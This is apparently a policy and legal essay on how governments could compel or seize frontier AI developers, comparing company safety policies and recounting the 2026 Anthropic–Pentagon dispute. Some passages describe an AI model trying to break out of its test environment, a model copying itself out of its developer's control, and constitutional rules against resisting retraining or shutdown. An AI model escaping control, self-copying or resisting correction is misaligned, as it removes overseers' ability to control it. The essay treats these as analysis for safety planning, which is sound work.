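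Some developers keep versions of their models without trained refusals, to test how dangerous the underlying capabilities are. This may be a practical weakness that the legal debate overlooks. A government that knew of such a version could demand it as an existing product instead of ordering the developer to retrain a model. The developer would then have to rely on the rule about items made only for its own use. A crisis safety plan should therefore cover where these versions are stored, who can access them, and how soon the company deletes them after testing.

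A government may get what it wants without resolving any of these legal questions. Baker notes that having a power available can be enough leverage, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been the point of Hegseth's threat.

### Whether a developer could leave the country

A company facing unfavorable laws at home might consider moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that the President could stop such a move without asking Congress. To escape American control, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. Redwood points to two sets of laws that obstruct this.

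Export controls cover advanced AI chips, even when a company ships its own chips to its own building abroad. The Commerce Department can add items to the control list quickly because Congress exempted export control rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure and from most ordinary judicial review. It can also send a single company a letter imposing a licensing requirement, as it did with Nvidia in 2022.

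The other law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve foreign banks, landlords or governments. He can take ownership of such property only during armed conflict. Willful violations of either law carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for disobeying a Title I order.

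Redwood's case is strongest on hardware. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Most of the data centers it rents are also in the United States. A company that abandoned those data centers would need new chips, and the government could threaten any manufacturer that depended on American equipment or software. The company would also lose its American banks and investors, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Redwood expects a public outcry that would push the President to act, and doubts that leaving slowly would avoid it.

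The argument is weaker for weights, which fit on a few storage drives. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licenses for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The emergency powers law also exempts "informational materials," which a developer could argue include weights. Redwood replies that a very capable model appearing abroad with no sign of a training run would reveal who was responsible, and that the government could arrest the executives involved. That might deter a company from sending its weights abroad, but it wouldn't recover a copy already there.

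The tariff ruling shows that judges will enforce limits on the emergency law. Redwood argues that the ruling does not apply to the power to block transactions, because tariffs are taxes and blocking a transaction is not. This argument is persuasive, since the law was meant to authorize blocking transactions.

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier probably can't move abroad against the government's will, and threatening to move would not deter a takeover. Individual researchers can still leave, but they can't take the weights. A company that wants a trustee in an allied country to hold a backup of its weights or safety records should, in peacetime, get any license it needs, because an application made during a confrontation would look like an escape attempt.

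### Seizure without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most American steel mills, which a strike was about to close. The companies sued within hours, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. No statute permitted it, and Congress had rejected such a power for labor disputes five years earlier.

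Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has since become the standard test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. A president who seized an AI developer without authorization from Congress would be in a weak legal position, partly because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

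Redwood relies on that lapse when it concludes that nationalization would be much harder than blocking a move. But the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the President order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces from any plant or facility able to produce them. If the company refuses, he can take over the facility and run it, in return for fair compensation. Refusal can also bring up to three years in prison. Congress wrote this law for factories, and a developer could argue that access to a model is a service rather than an article. Even so, the law lets the President respond to outright refusal with the takeover that a resistance commitment is supposed to prevent.

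The timing in *Youngstown* is less reassuring for AI developers than the result. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and then gave them back. That would be long enough to copy a model's weights many times and train the model to stop refusing requests. A court could order officials to delete every copy, but nobody outside the government could be sure that they had.

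### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts usually measure this by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. Compensation for a whole company is generally its market value. Compensation for a copy of its model weights is harder to calculate, because the company still has the original. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this clause and that their value lies in keeping others out. A government that kept its copy secret might therefore owe much less than one that shared it with the developer's competitors.

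*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how a government might also take control of a company for less than the price of the whole. If a firm has 100 million shares at $2 each, taking all of them costs $200 million, but 51 percent is enough for control and costs $102 million. The gap could be far wider for Anthropic. Before it went public in November 2026, with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, it set up two special shares. The Class T share, held by a trust, appoints a majority of the board. The Class F share, held by a company of the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither has any claim to Anthropic's economic value, so a government that took both would control the company without buying the rest of it.

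Porcaro expects a court to award some compensation, since control is worth something, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. Other shareholders would sue over their stock's fall in value. Their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. He concedes that the approach is novel, that judges might be skeptical, and that engineers could leave.

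The price matters only if the government has the authority to take the shares. Porcaro mentions *Youngstown* only briefly, but its rule that the president cannot seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution applies equally to two shares. With a statute, Porcaro's route would be quick and cause little disruption. The data centers would keep running and most employees would have the same managers the next morning, but a new board could repeal any safety policy the old one had adopted.

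Developers have one partial defense. In many technology companies, founders' shares turn into ordinary shares when they change hands. A developer's charter could similarly remove the special votes from control shares in any forced transfer, so the government would have to buy a majority of the shares to gain control. Congress could override this too, but it would have to do so openly.

### Emergency powers in Britain, China and France

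Other governments have broader powers to requisition property. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations in response to war, terrorism or other serious threats. These can provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation." The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down any of these regulations. The government did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic.

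China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires organizations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources once the state has ordered mobilization, with compensation for direct losses. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to support intelligence work at any time. A Chinese developer cannot realistically expect an independent court to suspend an order under either law.

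France rewrote its requisition law in 2023. The cabinet can now requisition any goods, services, companies or people needed to counter a threat to the life of the nation, even if that threat is only foreseeable. The power to requisition people is the important difference from American law. A safety researcher at the French developer Mistral might have to stay at work under a requisition, while one at OpenAI could resign.

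A plan written for one country may be unlawful in another. Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent company, so it could receive a British order to hand over a model that American export rules forbid it to release. The company should decide in advance which lawyers and officials it would call, because a promise to "follow the law" would not resolve the conflict.

### Promises that would survive an order

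The table applies American law to the promises a developer might put in a crisis safety plan. It assumes that the order is valid.

| Promise | Can the company keep it? |
|---|---|
| Require a signed, written order and check the signer's authority | Yes |
| Contest the order in court | Yes, but it normally has to comply unless a judge suspends the order |
| Record its objections and warn officials of the dangers | Yes, though secrecy rules may prevent publication |
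| Hand over safety records and test results with the model | Yes, subject to privacy and secrecy rules |
| Let staff resign rather than take part | Yes |
| Refuse outright | Probably not |
| Destroy or disable what the government has ordered | Almost certainly not |

Rozenshtein and Bullock both expect a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. This works tolerably well for access to a model, which the company can withdraw if it wins, but badly for the model's weights, because handing them over can't be undone. A developer should draft its court papers in advance and file them before the delivery date. It should also ask the judge for a temporary arrangement, such as letting the government use the model on the company's own servers until the case is decided.

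The same problem limits a promise to cooperate fully only after a court order or an act of Congress. The company can promise to contest anything less, but it can't safely promise to withhold cooperation in the meantime. If it refuses an order that it believes is invalid, it commits no offense if the courts agree, but its executives could go to prison if the courts uphold the order.

A developer that destroys its models to keep them from the government risks criminal prosecution. Federal sabotage law sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for destroying national-defense material with intent to obstruct the country's defense, and destroying records to impede a federal investigation carries the same maximum. Before any order exists, a developer is generally free to delete its own models unless a contract or lawsuit requires it to keep them. Routinely deleting old or especially dangerous versions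 is therefore a lawful precaution, but suddenly deleting models when the company knows officials are drafting an order could be evidence of criminal intent. A system built years earlier to erase weights automatically during a seizure falls somewhere between these two cases, and no court has ruled on one.

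## What developers and governments have already written down

A developer can lawfully promise to check an order, contest it in court, and hand over its safety records with the model. Anthropic's main safety policy, the 21-page *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains none of these promises and no clause on compelled transfers, nationalization or seizure. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in open conflict with the US government, yet on December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, dated July 8, as current.

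### Policies built around what a model can do

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds: helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones, having enough access and skill to carry out disastrous sabotage, and automating the work of top research teams. Anthropic describes the safeguards it plans for each. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the remaining danger is justified. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

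Other developers work in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine points. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The table compares Anthropic's policy and METR's findings on four other developers with what a crisis safety plan would need.

| Part of a crisis safety plan | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, December 2025 |
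|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses a capability threshold. Silent on state control | All four use capability thresholds |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trustees. Silent on orders from officials | All four have some form of oversight |
| Custody of weights | Security against theft. Silent on compelled transfer | All four have security against unauthorized access |
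| Safe shutdown | Delays to development and release in some cases. Silent on shutting down a model already in use | All four have conditions for halting deployment, and all but xAI for halting development |
| Continuity of safety staff | Silent | Not one of METR's nine points |
| Handover records | Regular Risk Reports. Silent on giving records to a successor | Not one of METR's nine points |
| Outside notice | Public reports and some outside review. Silent on government orders | Not one of METR's nine points |

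Parts of Anthropic's policy could still help in a takeover. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so someone whose job is to object would see a major government contract that required weaker safeguards. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious insider behavior and for training that departs from its published principles. If officials forced the company to retrain a model, the logs would record what had changed, and a later government could use them to reverse it.

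The public reports would be less useful because Anthropic may redact them to comply with national security restrictions, and its outside reviewers must also keep such matters confidential. But Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, so a new one might alert readers that something had happened, unless the law forbade that disclosure.

Anthropic can also change the policy easily. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the company's trustees, and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect.

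California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer included a crisis clause in its framework, disregarding that clause would break state law. A valid federal order would override the state law, so the clause would mainly help the developer resist informal pressure from officials who have not issued an order.

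### Provisions that a takeover could set off

Anthropic gives its most direct instructions about unlawful control to the model itself, in Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training and published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, for example by stealing its weights or training it without Anthropic's authorization. It should still not deceive anyone, commit sabotage, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic's own official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

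This works like a resistance commitment stored in the weights, so any stolen copy includes it. The instruction is clear when the captors are thieves or a foreign army. It may not protect anyone for long, because captors can retrain the model and Claude isn't supposed to resist retraining. That weakness is deliberate, since a model that resisted whenever it judged its controllers illegitimate would be dangerous if its judgment were wrong.

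The instruction is much less clear when the pressure comes from a lawful government. If an agency orders Anthropic to retrain Claude and the company obeys, the change reaches the model through normal procedures, without any theft. Claude also has no reliable way to check whether a court has upheld an order, or which of two rival leaders holds office. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov, the version a government would be most likely to press Anthropic to change, might therefore follow different rules.

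In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The company left the details to later agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A government project might claim to qualify for OpenAI's help under the charter. OpenAI's researchers could then bring it knowledge that officials can't get by issuing an order. But the charter places no duties on the project, such as keeping OpenAI's safeguards. The suggested trigger for helping is a forecast that experts would dispute, and OpenAI would have to judge whether a government pressing it to remove safeguards was "safety-conscious."

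Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it appoint a majority of the board. The trustees can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. If the company defends a risky model largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trustees must both approve the report. These powers could help against government pressure through contracts. If officials persuaded the CEO to weaken a safeguard, the trustees could request a review, and Anthropic would ask the reviewers to comment within 30 days, though the company could keep the review private. The trustees' powers would not restrain a government that had taken the trust's share, as in Porcaro's scenario.

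Some clauses could let state pressure on one developer weaken another's safeguards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that such a clause lets commitments change in response to events, but only by relaxing them. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

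Since February 2026, Anthropic's firmest promises to delay a model have depended on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If some competitors are careless, neither promise applies, although the company would still "strongly consider" a pause.

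A government could create that last situation without giving Anthropic any orders. Suppose officials took over another developer and removed its safeguards to speed up military work. Anthropic would have a careless competitor, so its promise to match careful competitors would lapse. If officials instead gave a copy of Anthropic's weights to a government project, the company might lose its lead and, with it, its duty to delay. A crisis safety plan should therefore specify whether a government project counts as a competitor.

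### How company promises have fared

Companies have also dropped promises without being ordered to. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy, but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had made the pledge after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone program. Both companies could make these changes without anyone else's consent because the documents were their own.

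Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic made its most important change in February 2026, when it withdrew this commitment. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

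The argument is reasonable, but a developer under government pressure could make it too. If refusing an order means that a less careful rival gets the work, complying can always look safer.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In April 2026 the company gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped guaranteeing the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees. A change in May 2025 matters more for a takeover. Anthropic decided that its main security standard need not withstand sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from theft. But a government may be able to obtain the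 weights without an order, by recruiting or threatening an employee.

The broadest test of company promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

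The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly. The scores for protecting model weights may reflect secrecy as well as neglect. The scores also come from a time when the government wanted companies to be more careful, so they can't show how many companies would keep a promise if the government wanted them to break it.

By METR's account, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. Only twelve policies existed by December 2025, even though publishing a document is one of the easiest promises a company can keep and no government was trying to stop them.

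### What the US government has put in writing

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, set up voluntary government access to models before release. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation." The law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the order's other directions to federal agencies. They must strengthen their cybersecurity, make more use of AI in defending computer systems, and prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. None of these directions addresses a change in who controls a developer.

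The order's history shows the risk of planning around government policy. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord says companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and appoint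 an independent board committee to receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

All four layers are meant to catch the company's mistakes. If officials made a developer remove a safeguard, the auditor could report the removal, but the report would go to a board that had already agreed to it or no longer ran the company. The President's signature may help more than the reporting lines, because a developer under pressure from his administration could point out that he had endorsed independent audits. That might embarrass officials even if it didn't bind them.

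Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Congress should include such embedded evaluators in AI legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of development. These evaluators would probably notice a takeover before any other outsider. For them to alert others, a plan would have to specify whom they may tell and what they may still disclose after a secrecy order. New management could otherwise end a voluntary arrangement as soon as it took over.

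Amodei also welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could also be useful if the US government suddenly seized an American developer, since Beijing might interpret the seizure as preparation for war.

One bill, *S. 2938* (2025), does mention nationalization. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 to create a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*, developers would have to take part in testing and supply materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data. They could not deploy a system without complying.

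The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would also have the program develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by early February 2026.

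The provision is about whether officials should nationalize a developer, and it doesn't cover planning to keep safeguards running during the takeover. Its trigger is also vague. Experts disagree about how close superintelligence is, and officials who wanted control of a developer would have a reason to judge superintelligence likely.

The testing program could help or harm a crisis safety plan. Government staff who had tested a model would know its dangers before they had to run it. But if the department kept a copy of the weights, a later administration could use the model without taking over the company. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting how long the department may keep the weights and what it may do with them. Congress could also require any nationalization option to include keeping safety staff and setting a date for restoring suspended safeguards.

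### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse starts where the bill stops, with the government already in charge. She based her seven safety features on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The body of the paper doesn't report how many people she interviewed, so the features are better treated as informed advice than as a measure of expert opinion. The seven features are channels for reporting danger, pause protocols, an oversight board, audit and risk monitoring, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, a project to verify international agreements, and a plan for automated research.

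The first three would work together in an emergency. Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. She tells a designated contact, who halts the training run at once. The contact is a senior employee who has no dealings with the model while on duty, so the model can't persuade them to let the run continue. Within about an hour, the engineer justifies the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat is credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear about it within several more hours. The board then decides whether training may resume.

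Hastings-Woodhouse compares the engineer's power to pause the project to that of a Toyota worker, who can pull a cord to stop the production line. She acknowledges that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

Before training resumed, the technical staff would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They would also need one at four routine checkpoints: before and after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it more access. The board could let them proceed only by a supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks fully convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible yet, so following these rules would probably mean long pauses.

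She models the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five expert members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the new board's decisions would be binding.

The other features deal with slower dangers. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that people followed the rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not manage the risks, because managers may be tempted to understate them. The planning division's crisis plans would also cover an American pause and a Chinese breakthrough, and would be as detailed as the nuclear war plan the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. A national laboratory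 would develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties. Finally, the project would limit the authority and speed it gives to AI researchers, since work that goes 30 times faster may need 30 times as many hours of human review.

The board is this design's strongest protection against a government that wants to remove safeguards. The President could stop a training run alone, but the proposal gives him no power to restart one. To do that, he would have to persuade the board or defy a statute, which is a much higher barrier than any company policy. However, he would choose the board's members, and the proposal doesn't specify who could dismiss them.

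A larger gap is that the board's authority covers technical safety but leaves the strategic use of AI to other officials. A model that reliably spied on the government's opponents could pass every checkpoint, because it would be working as its operators intended. Hastings-Woodhouse places the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, except for the planning division's scenario of a power grab by insiders. She suggests responding to that scenario with emergency shutdowns and military intervention, but the country's leaders would control both if they were behind the power grab.

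The best protection against such leaders is a route for information to leave the executive branch. Inspectors general are one such route. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees the unclassified parts within 60 days. Whistleblower law is another, but contractors have to show "a substantial and specific danger," which is hard when experts disagree about the risks of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could change this rule now, and the change would protect employees of private developers who later worked for the state.

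Developers could also adopt some of the features themselves. Officials would find it easier to keep an engineer's existing right to halt a training run, or an existing panel that has to resolve dissents, than to create either during a takeover.

### A registry of if-then plans

Even if every organization had a good plan, the plans might conflict. Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments have concentrated on preventing disasters and done little to coordinate their responses if prevention fails. In a crisis, they would discuss some of the most important questions for the first time. He proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, somewhat like the plans that large banks file for their own failure, but shared among many kinds of organization.

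A public authority would run the registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The scenarios could be widely available, but access to the plans would be restricted.

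Mengesha's scenarios include a cyberattack that undermines safety at biological laboratories and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. The panel could add a government takeover. Suppose an agency orders a developer to move its weights to a classified network. The developer plans to send five monitoring engineers with the model, the cloud provider plans to freeze all transfers until a court rules, and the agency plans to cancel every existing employee's access on the first day. Each plan makes sense alone, but together they would leave the model stuck between two networks and the engineers locked out of both. Anyone who compared the three plans in peacetime would see the problem.

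Organizations would post bonds or buy insurance to discourage empty promises, and would forfeit money if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. Good plans could earn rewards such as lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha thinks openness alone might achieve a lot, and cites climate experiments in which players stopped cooperating once they were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe was. Those experiments support the registry only indirectly, because they concern uncertainty about the danger, while the registry would mainly reduce uncertainty about what other people will do.

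He also admits that organizations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, that a full registry could create false confidence, and that companies or officials might capture the process of choosing scenarios. This last risk is much more serious if the pressure comes from the state. The authority could keep takeovers off the list of scenarios. It could also give a low score to any developer that planned to contest orders in court, shutting it out of government contracts.

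The bonds would be weak too. A $100 million bond may persuade a developer to spend $20 million on preparations, but it won't persuade one to defy a government that threatens $2 billion of its business. Companies also owe no penalties for acts that result from obeying an order under the Defense Production Act, so a developer that obeyed an order to abandon its plan could probably keep its bond.

The registry's most useful feature against state pressure is that government agencies would also have to file plans. An agency might have to name the official who would take custody of a model and the safeguards it would keep running. An agency that broke its plan would lose little financially, since any money it forfeited would belong to taxpayers, but Congress and the courts could compare its conduct with the dated plan.

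Such a document is more useful if the agency can't alter or withdraw it. Mengesha suggests that registries could begin with a group of developers or an agreement between two countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. A copy in London, with technical details removed to satisfy export and secrecy rules, would preserve an American agency's promises even if officials in Washington deleted their copy.

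## Two confrontations between the US government and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic had no crisis safety plan at the start of 2026, but its military contracts contained two limits. The Pentagon demanded their removal, and Anthropic fought the demand in two courts. The dispute is the best public evidence so far of what happens when a frontier developer's own government wants it to drop a commitment. In June the government issued a binding order about who could use Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company obeyed it on the day it arrived.

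### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick and attack a target without human involvement. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

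That fall the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

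An episode in January made the talks harder. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Michael learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael later cited the episode as a reason to fear that Claude might stop working during a mission.

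On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the provision. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

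Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men issued their orders on social media. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, and over the following days the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

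The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2. Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes on March 3, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it had sued. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

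Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors, none of whom had raised these concerns. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes Anthropic as the exception among model-makers in refusing the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the blacklisting. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers' models were still available to the military. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the two uses, but the military may still have been able to use other companies' models for them.

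### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under one of the two statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other suit went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26 she temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

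Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused in private. She replied that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Michael had written in his memo that the danger had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Officials had also acted as if they did not believe in the danger. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services as essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

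She also found that a hearing might have prevented a basic mistake. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat, but the company has no means of doing so. By the summer the government had dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin thought this implausible, partly because the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

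The statute at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not openly stated contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment instead came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

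The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

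Anthropic couldn't access a model once it was deployed, but this did not reassure the majority. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon would eventually need new versions and that Anthropic would train each of them.

The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, while the majority accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly and could hear the company afterward. Lin also thought the government was retaliating for speech, while the majority thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

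Each court may be right about the actions it reviewed. Hegseth tied the supply chain threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the majority's explanation of the military exclusion. That explanation can't account for Hegseth's wider ban, which would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized that ban.

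| Government action | Status after the rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's ban on use by federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
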